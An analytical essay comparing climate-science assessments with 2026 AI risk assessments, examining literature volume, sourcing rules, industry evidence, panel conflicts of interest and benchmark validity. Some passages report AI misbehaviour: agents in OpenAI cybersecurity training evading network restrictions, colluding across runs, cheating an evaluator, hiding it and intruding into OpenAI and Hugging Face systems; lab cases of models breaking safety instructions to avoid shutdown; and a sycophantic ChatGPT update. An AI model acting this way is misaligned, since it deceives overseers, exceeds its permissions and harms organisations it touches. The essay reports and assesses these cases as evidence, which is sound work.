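Most of the climate literature deals with other questions. The IPCC now says that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming, and that the Earth's surface was 1.1 °C warmer in 2011–2020 than in the late 19th century. Khojasteh's team found a relative shift since 1990 from the physical science to impacts, adaptation and ways to cut emissions. They also found that research became much more international, from one international study for every 20 domestic ones in 1990 to nearly 12 for every 20 in 2021. For a minister in a low-lying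 country, a study of local flooding is more useful than narrowing the range of global warming estimates by another tenth of a degree.

Uncertainty about AI risk will therefore not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of papers. Two hundred thousand climate papers did little to narrow the range until researchers had several independent ways to estimate the same quantity and a method for combining them.

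### Climate and AI side by side

The table compares three climate assessments with the two main AI assessments of 2026. The climate figures for 1990 and 2021 are for Working Group I, except that the literature column covers the whole field and the sources for 1990 cover the whole assessment.

| Assessment | Literature at the time | Sources cited | Time taken | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | No comparable count | Mainly five model runs | A five-day meeting | 9 |
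| IPCC first assessment, 1990 | About 1,000 publications | About 600–700 | Under two years | About 170 contributors |
| IPCC sixth assessment, 2021 | About 550,000–570,000 publications | 13,487 | Three and a half years | 234 |
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | About 2,000–45,000 publications | 1,451 | About a year | Over 30 |
| UN Panel's Preliminary Report, July 2026 | About 2,000–45,000 publications | 386, with duplicates | About three months | 40 |

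Callaghan and colleagues projected the size of the climate literature in 2021 from data up to 2018. The time for that report is counted from January 2018, when its authors were chosen according to the IPCC, to its approval in August 2021.

How far AI research trails climate research depends on how one counts the AI literature. The low figure, about 2,000 papers from leading conferences, puts AI roughly where climate research was in the early 1990s, between the IPCC's first and second assessments. The high figure, 45,000, puts it soon after 2000, since Callaghan and colleagues' counts add up to about 31,000 climate publications by the end of 2000 and 70,000 by the end of 2006. The low figure is probably the better guide for risks specific to advanced AI, and the high figure for problems that advanced systems share with ordinary machine learning.

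Working Group I cites more than nine times as many sources as the *International AI Safety Report*, but it also had about seven times as many authors. It cites about 58 sources per author, not far from the AI report's 44. Much of the gap therefore comes from the size of the teams, which makes it a weaker guide to how much research exists. The AI report's later references include a paper on strengthening bridges, another on standardisation in health care, and the IPCC's own synthesis report of 2023. Drawing on older fields is sensible when discussing how societies withstand shocks, but it means that the report's total of 1,451 sources overstates the number of studies about AI.

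The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 386 entries, but some are repeated, leaving at most 368 different sources. Two further entries, on health care in African languages, have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must contain an error. The Panel had an average of about 50 sources for each of its seven domains.

The climate report also received far more review. Reviewers sent Working Group I just over 78,000 comments on its drafts, about 330 per author. No AI assessment has had comparable scrutiny, and a team with three months or a year could hardly have answered so many comments.

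### Physical laws, long records and shared experiments

Climate scientists can check every model against undisputed physical laws. Energy, water and carbon are conserved, so a model in which heat disappears has a fault. These laws also don't change, so a sound measurement from 1979 is still evidence about the planet scientists study today. This is one reason Charney's estimate has lasted.

AI researchers have found some regularities, such as how performance improves with computing power, but these are patterns in data from particular kinds of systems, and a new design or training method can change them. No conservation law limits how deceptive or persuasive a model can be. If two teams disagree about these traits, neither can show from first principles that the other is wrong.

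Climate assessments also draw on long records. Thermometer readings cover much of the world from the mid-19th century, continuous measurements of carbon dioxide began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and air bubbles in Antarctic ice preserve about 800,000 years of the atmosphere's history. Modellers can test their models by running them over a past period and comparing the results with what happened. The public record of general-purpose AI is only a few years long. It contains incidents and some documented crimes, but no large disaster that researchers could use to check a forecast of one.

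The third advantage is coordination. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, modelling groups around the world run the same experiments with the same inputs, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide or an agreed path of future emissions. Any differences in the results must therefore come from the models or from natural variability. Charney's group had two teams to compare, and the IPCC now has dozens. The World Climate Research Programme coordinates this work independently of the IPCC. The IPCC issued its statement of May 2026 because news reports had wrongly credited it with a paper on emissions scenarios that came from the comparison project. It explained that it doesn't run models or make measurements itself.

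AI research has no joint programme on that scale and no equivalent of climate sensitivity, a quantity with a fixed definition that generations of climate scientists have estimated. Researchers haven't settled on what to measure when they study the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, so a UN assessor comparing results from ten teams will often find that each team used a different test.

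This affects forecasts most. The late-2024 article on the OECD's website says that AI research has no widely accepted method for long-term forecasting and relies heavily on surveys of experts, whose estimates can differ by decades or even centuries. Climate scientists can't predict what people will do either, so they use scenarios to estimate how much warming would follow if emissions took a certain path. The sixth assessment used five illustrative scenarios. Bengio and colleagues have started to do something similar, using scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. But climate scientists can run their scenarios through models of the physics, and nobody has an equivalent model for estimating how much danger would follow from a given path of AI investment.

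### A subject that can be copied but keeps changing

AI researchers have one advantage over climate scientists in that they can run controlled experiments on the systems they study. The UN Panel cites laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A researcher with access to the same model can repeat the situation a thousand times, changing one sentence in the instructions to see whether the behaviour stops. With enough access, the researcher can also retrain the model or examine its internal activity. Climate scientists can rerun the 20th century with less coal only in a simulation. In principle, AI researchers could settle some questions about cause and effect in weeks, while comparable questions about the climate would take decades.

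In practice the advantage is smaller, because many of the systems belong to companies. Only a developer can inspect a model that it keeps private, whereas anyone can measure the temperature outdoors. Industry produced 51 notable models in 2023 and universities 15, according to the same OECD article, and industry also holds most of the data on how people use AI. Researchers can't reproduce AI's effects on society in a laboratory. Economists, for example, can't withhold advanced AI from half the world's labour markets to create a control group, so research on jobs faces much the same problem as research on the climate.

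AI systems can also improve greatly in the time it takes to write an assessment. One study that the UN Panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Working Group I took 42 months to write its 2021 report. In that time, task length would grow 64-fold at the slower rate and more than a thousandfold at the faster one. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The leading systems have since gone far beyond that.

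A finding about a 2023 model may still hold for its successors, but someone has to check, which costs money and seldom earns a researcher much recognition. Climate research has no comparable problem, because carbon dioxide absorbs heat just as it did when Charney's group met. The 1,451 sources in the AI report therefore lose value faster than the 13,487 in the climate report. Findings about people, institutions, and weaknesses that persist across generations of models may last longer. An assessor would be wise to treat evidence about what the best systems can do as a record of past systems once it is more than a year old.

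### When there is too much to read

A larger body of research can be harder to assess. Researchers published about 202,000 climate papers from 2014 to 2018, nearly as many as in the previous three decades. Callaghan and colleagues expected around 350,000 over the whole sixth assessment period. That is almost 450 papers for each of the 782 volunteers who wrote the three main reports alongside their other jobs. When the study came out, Max Callaghan told the science news service idw that scientists could no longer keep track of even their own fields.

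The IPCC's rules call for assessments that are "comprehensive, objective, open and transparent". Its first assessment cited about 60% as many studies as the Web of Science listed on climate change, and its fifth cited 20% as many. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) gives a figure of around 15% for the sixth. Some of the decline may be good, since authors with more papers to choose from can pick better ones. But readers can't tell whether the authors left a paper out because it was weak or because none of them had seen it.

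Callaghan and colleagues used software to sort 400,000 papers into 140 topics, based on which words occur together in their abstracts, and compared each topic's share of the literature with its share of the IPCC's citations. Biochar, a charcoal that can store carbon in soil, was 3.6 times as common in the literature as in the citations, and research on buildings was 3.3 times as common. Work on adaptation was over-represented in the citations by a factor of 2.2. The study also showed that a common criticism of the IPCC, that it neglects the social sciences, was out of date. They were under-represented in the third assessment, but by the fifth they were the most over-represented discipline, at 1.3 times their share of the literature. Callaghan and colleagues don't argue that citations should match the literature exactly, because experts should use their judgement about what is relevant.

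New subjects are especially easy to miss. Biochar was absent from the climate literature before the fifth assessment period and then appeared in it nearly 1,800 times. Work in languages other than English is also easy to miss. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC’s climate science report* estimates that only 11 of the sources cited by Working Group I were not in English, although about a fifth of the authors and editors who answered a survey recalled assessing some non-English work. A large literature also leads to long reports. Two of the three main reports of the sixth assessment exceed 2,000 pages and the third exceeds 3,000, so Al Khourdajie worries that readers will struggle to find results left out of the summaries. The *International AI Safety Report* has about 220 pages and the UN Panel's report about 60, short enough that a busy official might read them.

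AI assessors may face the same problem sooner than their small reference lists suggest. The 1,451 references in the *International AI Safety Report* equal about 3% of the broad count of AI safety articles, and the UN Panel's list equals less than 1%, both well below the IPCC's 15%. Much of the literature in that broad count concerns ordinary machine learning, so there may be good reasons to leave it out, but neither body has published a comparison like the one for climate. If the broad literature keeps growing by a third each year, it will match the output of climate research by about 2028. Some of the most serious topics may still have only a few dozen papers by then.

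Software can help with the reading. Al Khourdajie describes systems that learn from a sample of papers labelled by experts and then screen the rest, or that keep a map of the research up to date as new studies appear. In 2025 he thought such tools could not weigh conflicting findings or judge the quality of a study, and he wanted experts to keep doing that work. The models have improved a lot since then, but Buck and colleagues raise a problem that better models would not solve. Hundreds of scientists reach a shared understanding by arguing over the evidence, and governments accept the result because they took part in the process. If anyone can generate a rival assessment from the same papers, groups with an agenda can produce their own versions, and an official body will have to explain why governments should prefer its reading.

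## Journals, preprints and company reports as sources of evidence

Governments have more reason to trust an official assessment if its authors follow known rules about which sources they may use. The IPCC learned this from a mistake in its 2007 assessment, which said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Its authors had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. No study supported the date. The IPCC expressed regret in 2010 and tightened its procedure after an outside review that year.

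### Rules for choosing sources

IPCC authors must give priority to peer-reviewed literature, meaning papers that other experts checked before publication. They may also use grey literature, the reports that companies, governments and institutes publish outside journals and conferences, because some facts appear nowhere else. They must first judge the quality of any such source, and reviewers can ask for a copy if it is hard to obtain. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs, social media and personal communications are not acceptable. The 2021 report on the physical science could cite a journal paper only if the journal had accepted it by the end of January, about six months before the report came out.

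The *International AI Safety Report* could hardly rely only on peer-reviewed work, because much of the research on its main topics exists only as preprints, papers that researchers release before or without peer review. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio's team committed to citing only high-quality sources, whether peer-reviewed or not. Its signs of quality included an original contribution, a clear description of the methods, a frank account of their limits, fair treatment of objections, and influence in the field. These criteria are sensible, but they leave a lot to the judgement of whoever picks the sources, and influence tends to favour famous laboratories. The team also put an asterisk beside anything an AI company had published, and beside any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies.

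The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published no comparable rules. It says only that its July report reflects the best available evidence and that members had full discretion over the content. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden asked the Panel to explain how it assesses evidence and chooses priorities. Even a basic rule would have caught some problems, such as a reference list entry that cites an OpenAI "company communication" about a $110 billion funding round but gives no address where a reader could find it.

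### What the UN Panel cites

The table sorts 77 of the 386 entries in the Panel's list, taking every fifth entry from number 5 to number 385. It classifies each entry by the version the Panel cited, even where a refereed version exists.

| Kind of source | Example | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers | A randomised trial of AI note-taking for doctors | 23 | 30% |
| Conference papers | A chatbot for health workers in Rwanda | 9 | 12% |
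| Preprints | Whether models can tell that they are being tested | 10 | 13% |
| Working papers, mostly in economics | The Danish study of AI and jobs | 7 | 9% |
| Official reports, laws and treaties | An OECD report on school performance | 10 | 13% |
| Institutes and civil society | Epoch AI's data on spending by cloud companies | 10 | 13% |
| Company documents | Google DeepMind's safety framework | 3 | 4% |
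| News reports | An acquittal over AI-generated robocalls | 3 | 4% |
| Books | A study of how surveillance discourages speech | 2 | 3% |

Journal and conference papers make up 42% of the sample. The sample has only 77 entries, so the share for the whole list could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Some classifications are also debatable. Three of the conference papers come from workshops, which usually have lighter refereeing, and one of the journals is a law review, a kind of journal that students usually edit. Two of the working papers come from the International Monetary Fund and the International Labour Organization and could count as official reports.

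A low share of refereed papers isn't a fault in itself. The Panel has to cite a treaty when it writes about the treaty, and the International Energy Agency is a better source on electricity use than most journals. The share matters less than which findings the refereed papers support. The 23 journal papers cover subjects such as education, health care, farming, lending, privacy, water use and political polarisation. None is about loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons. The sampled study of whether models recognise when they are being tested is a preprint, and so are the two on the reliability and autonomy of AI agents.

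Entries 11 to 34, which mostly concern frontier models (the most capable ones) and how to test and oversee them, show the same pattern. Of these 24 entries, nine are preprints, seven are company documents, four are conference papers, two come from institutes, one is the *International AI Safety Report*, and only one is a journal paper. Under the Safety Report's rule, at least nine of the 24 would carry an asterisk, compared with five of the 77 in the wider sample. A climate assessor would therefore find the Panel's evidence on frontier models unusual, but its evidence on schools and hospitals fairly ordinary.

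### Are preprints good enough?

Preprints appear quickly, which matters a great deal in this field. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released its study of how long a software task AI agents can complete. A refereed version followed at the NeurIPS conference that December. If the length doubles every four to seven months, as the study found, it would have more than doubled by then and could have quadrupled. An assessor who waited for the refereed version would have given governments badly outdated information.

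Anyone can also criticise a preprint, and sometimes that works better than review by two or three anonymous referees. The AI Disclosures Project, a research group that studies what AI companies reveal, released *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* as a working paper in spring 2025. Changbai Li of Oregon State University spotted an error in it, and the team thanked Li publicly in its summary a few days later.

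Open criticism of a preprint depends on someone making the effort to check it and having the means to do so. In late 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper reporting that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of an AI tool. Leading economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it, although readers could study only its argument and not the data. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

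Peer review can also change what a paper claims. The Panel cites two versions of one study of AI in mathematics lessons without noting that they are the same study. The 2024 working paper is titled *Generative AI can harm learning*, and the 2025 journal version is titled *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The second title fits the results better, because students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam, while a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm.

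Conference and journal referees seldom rerun experiments, so their approval is only limited evidence that the results are correct. A preprint with public data and an openly available model may deserve more trust than a refereed paper about a private model that the company has since withdrawn. A useful test for any source is whether anyone outside the team could have found a mistake in it. By that test, company evidence is often weaker than its scientific presentation suggests.

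### How much of the research comes from companies

The working paper that Li corrected is also the largest comparison of academic and corporate research on generative AI. The team collected 9,439 papers written at five leading AI companies and six prominent American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They split credit for each paper and its citations by authorship, so if three of a paper's four authors worked at Google, Google received three-quarters of the credit. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the papers into eight categories.

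According to the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), Google DeepMind had 69,453 citations for generative AI research of all kinds, more than the top four universities combined. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any university in the comparison. However, citations measure attention, and papers about a company's own popular products attract a lot of it. The comparison also excludes universities outside the United States.

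The team's best-known finding is that 96% of the companies' safety research concerned the stage before deployment, including work on alignment, benchmarking and interpretability. Only 4% dealt with problems that may appear once people use a product, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial harm, and copyright. This division is a little crude, since alignment training also affects how a model behaves with users after deployment. Commercial motives may not explain the neglect, either. Silva found that under 1% of safety papers at leading conferences, from all kinds of institutions, used evidence from deployed systems. Academics probably avoid the subject because they have no data.

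The UN Panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel's own claims about AI capabilities depend heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, and that the Panel does not explain how it corrects for this. They cite the doubling time for software tasks as an example, which seems harsh. METR, which produced the estimate, is not a developer, and a leading conference accepted its study. Its main tie to the companies is that it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models.

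A better example concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, traces the Panel's claims about the model to two Anthropic pages and a blog post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and took part in Anthropic's project to fix such flaws. The post calls this a closed circle, and the Panel should have told readers about Mozilla's connection to Anthropic. But Mozilla was describing repairs to its own browser, whose code is public, so other programmers can check much of what it reported.

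### What only developers can see

Developers have evidence that outsiders mostly lack. They can study models before release, as well as models they never release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. This is prudent, but it leaves independent researchers with the least access to the models that worry developers most. Developers also know what is in the training data. Without that knowledge, an outsider can't be sure whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

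Usage logs, the third kind, record what people ask, what the model replies, which outside tools it uses and when a safety filter activates. The Panel reports that about one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, which nobody could calculate without such records. But a company that has the logs may not look for problems in them. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT absurdly agreeable. The company had compared versions on real users with good results, though some expert testers had felt that something was off. It later admitted that it had no specific test for this kind of flattery before deployment. Outsiders learned about the problem from users' complaints and then from OpenAI's explanation.

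Incidents inside companies are the hardest to study. From May to July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion into its systems, but only OpenAI held the full record of what the agents had done beforehand. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the September brief on the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR. These sources are better than one company's account, but the evidence from inside OpenAI still depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. The Panel acknowledges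 that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

Companies can influence how people interpret an incident as well as how much they know about it. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel blamed the model for what was really poor security and oversight at OpenAI. In the paper's view, AI companies present failures of testing as startling behaviour by machines, which also advertises how powerful the machines are. The paper also objects that the Panel treated the agents' written reasoning as a sign of motive, for example when the Panel wrote that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the good of the group.

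The objection about motive is fair, because a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the broader charge is less fair. In the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It also warned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Both explanations could be true. To tell how much each contributed, researchers would need to repeat the training under different conditions, and few outside the company could do so.

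### What disclosure laws change

Two laws now require some of this information. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and notify a state office of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

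The laws have so far been of limited benefit to assessors. The European summaries describe training data too broadly to show whether it included a particular test question. California keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Its definition of an incident is also narrow, because losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face breach, so it would have qualified, if at all, under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. The laws mainly lead companies to write more safety documents, which are useful but are also the kind of source that IPCC authors have to examine most carefully.

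The AI Disclosures Project proposed going further, with three streams of data for high-risk uses:

- activity logs, processed so that they don't reveal individual users;
- detailed records of inputs, outputs and safety interventions;
- documents listing a model's versions, training information and known limitations.

Researchers would get limited samples, approved auditors could search the data more fully, and regulators would have the most access. Companies already collect much of this data in standard formats to keep their products running, so the extra technical work should be modest. The bigger obstacle is legal, because the logs a company shares could be used as evidence in lawsuits against it. The project therefore suggests legal protection for researchers, and for companies that take part in good faith. With this data, assessors could at last compare how safeguards perform in tests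 and in everyday use.

### Who pays, and who sits on the Panel

Readers also have to consider the interests of those who assess the evidence. Four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Oweke adds that governments broadly agreed that the Panel should be independent of such companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unwelcome research by their own staff.

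Others had proposed stricter rules before the UN chose the members. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government, but would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, wanted to consult companies but exclude industry-backed members, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. A total ban would deprive the Panel of some practical knowledge of how companies build and test their models. But members must follow their employers' confidentiality rules, so a Google employee can't simply tell the Panel about an unreleased model. The Oxford compromise would have given the Panel much of the same knowledge without giving companies' employees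 a vote on the findings.

The Panel's funding is a separate concern. The July report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. A July 2025 draft of the founding resolution (UN, 2025) had encouraged states, companies, banks and foundations to contribute, provided they did so publicly. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel gives no amounts or conditions for the donations and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They say this is not evidence of capture. They disclose more in their own article, stating that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel and that their publisher has taken Omidyar money.

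On 25 September, four days after the Panel released its brief, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties don't show that anyone altered a finding, and the brief was not favourable to OpenAI. But some people who fund AI companies also fund research on AI risk, so they might influence the choice of subjects more than how leniently a company is treated.

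Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, according to the Panel's FAQ. As UN experts on mission, they have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The people who help with drafting report to the Panel on content and to United Nations University on administrative matters. These safeguards protect the Panel's text from direct orders, but they do less to prevent subtler influence, because the public can't see the declarations and the UN has not described any committee that reviews them.

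The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN Panel could adopt the European Medicines Agency's approach within weeks at almost no cost. It has good reason to do so because it asks governments to accept unwelcome findings about rich companies.

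Some interests are not commercial. At least five of the 77 sampled references have a Panel member as an author, which is normal when an assessment body recruits leading researchers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Tucker and colleagues note that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they say readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgement or the make-up of the Panel. Only 14 of the 77 sampled references deal mainly with frontier models, AI agents or the computing power behind them, so the reference list doesn't show the same emphasis. But a summary can still focus on a topic that few of its references cover, and only a published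 method would show how the Panel set its priorities.

### Missing places and languages

The Panel acknowledges that countries contribute unevenly to the evidence on AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The Panel finds that data and the expertise to evaluate models are concentrated in the same places. Most governments therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local conditions.

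Only three of the Panel's 386 references have titles in a language other than English. Two are posts by Russian technology companies about their models, and the third is a French government page on mental health. None is a research paper, and none is in Chinese, although China is the second-largest developer of advanced AI. Many Chinese researchers publish in English, so their work isn't absent, but an assessor who reads only English will miss most of what Chinese officials and local journals write about AI accidents in China.

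The gap affects some conclusions more than others. A flaw in how a model handles computer code is probably about the same in Nairobi and New York. Findings about jobs are harder to apply to other countries. The Panel's measured effects on employment come from the United States and Denmark, two rich countries with good records, and the sampled study of Latin America estimates how many jobs are exposed to AI, not how AI has affected them. Safety tests in English are a poor guide to how the same model responds to a patient who writes in Amharic.

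A strict preference for peer-reviewed sources would make this imbalance worse. Two of the three workshop papers in the sample concern Africa: the one on Rwandan health workers and a survey of language technology for health care in African languages. Researchers in poorer countries often have less money for journal fees and conference travel, and local agencies may be the only ones recording how a system works in a rural clinic. The IPCC admits grey literature partly for such reasons. If the UN Panel writes source rules, it could require stronger evidence from a company with billions of dollars and private data than from a small team that publishes everything it has.

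## Whether tests of AI systems measure risk

We can know who produced a test result and who checked it without knowing what the result means. Suppose a health ministry hears that the best models answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, and wants to know whether a chemical attack has become more likely. To conclude from the score that it has, the ministry would have to assume that a model that passes the test can also do useful chemistry, that it will do so for a real user despite its safeguards, and that its help will lead to injuries. The last assumption depends on whether the user can get the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid arrest.

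Researchers have most closely studied whether test scores show what an AI system can do, so the problems with that inference are well documented. They know less about how a system's capabilities affect its behaviour in everyday use, and much of what they know comes from AI companies. Evidence is scarcest on how often that behaviour harms people, which is what a ministry most needs to know.

### What a benchmark score stands for

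Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and "reasoning" or "safety" in an AI model poses the same problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a marking rule, used to score and compare AI systems on such a property. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its questions are grade-school word problems, and a model scores a point if its answer exactly matches the correct one.

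In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language model benchmarks measure the properties they are meant to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to cut these to 522, then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about the property being measured, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

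About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but experts dispute nearly half of those definitions, so only about 41% of the benchmarks rested on a definition that most researchers would accept. Tests of alignment, 8% of the total, often used disputed definitions because there is no settled meaning of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores.

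The choice of questions can also make scores misleading. Some benchmarks borrow problems from a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from datasets that were readily available, and another 27% took some of their questions that way.

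These percentages are rough. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But even if the 16% figure were wrong by half, most papers would still be ranking models without checking whether the differences are real. The review covers benchmarks of every kind. Danger is harder to define than arithmetic, so tests of danger are unlikely to do better than the average benchmark.

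### Leaked answers and easy tests

A model learns from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. Researchers call this contamination. The model can then score well from memory and still fail on similar questions it has never seen. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that test makers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason, though secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions' quality.

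If a model has trained on the questions in a test, known as contamination, the effect on a risk assessment depends on what the test measures. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is on a test of scientific knowledge, so the assessment tends to overstate risk. When the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, a model that has trained on those requests may refuse them but comply with others, and the assessment tends to understate risk.

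Benchmarks also become too easy. The Panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on GPQA Diamond was 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These figures stop in the spring of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

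A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divided the gap by its standard error, SE, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE, and saturation = exp(−R²)

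The result runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 when the top five are too close to tell apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which the study calls high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. A few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and to stop these from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. The formula therefore treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 95% on that test and the fifth scores 93%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points and saturation is 0.70. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is a tenth as large and saturation is practically zero. When the team used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking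 from least to most saturated hardly changed, so it is more reliable than the categories.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, since a longer test has a smaller standard error. The effect of age is modest: 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence about whether privacy helps.

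Saturation is a nuisance for a company choosing between two models, but it matters more in risk assessment, because a model's failure on a hard test is one of the few simple reasons to think it harmless in that respect. Once models pass, the test no longer provides that reassurance, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. Assessors then need a harder test that is closer to the actual task, and the Panel notes that few organisations have invested enough to build one.

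### Measuring ability in human hours

METR, the nonprofit behind the doubling time that the Panel cites, tried to find a scale that AI systems would not reach the top of so quickly. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with every answer marked by software. The easiest task, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person a few seconds, while a harder one, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

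The researchers then paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without a timing, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times.

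Agents do worse as tasks get longer, and a curve describes the decline. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the chance that an agent succeeds is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls and *h* is the agent's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%. With β at about 0.86, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. That value of β fits what the METR team found, since the length at which models reached 80% success was four to six times shorter than the length at which they reached 50%.

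The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

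This pattern affects how well a 50% horizon measures the risk of misuse. A hospital needs a system that almost never fails, so a 50% horizon overstates what the system can do for it. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time. But if GPT-5 fails a third of the tasks however often it tries, more attempts can't raise the attacker's success rate above two-thirds.

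### From two seconds to a work week
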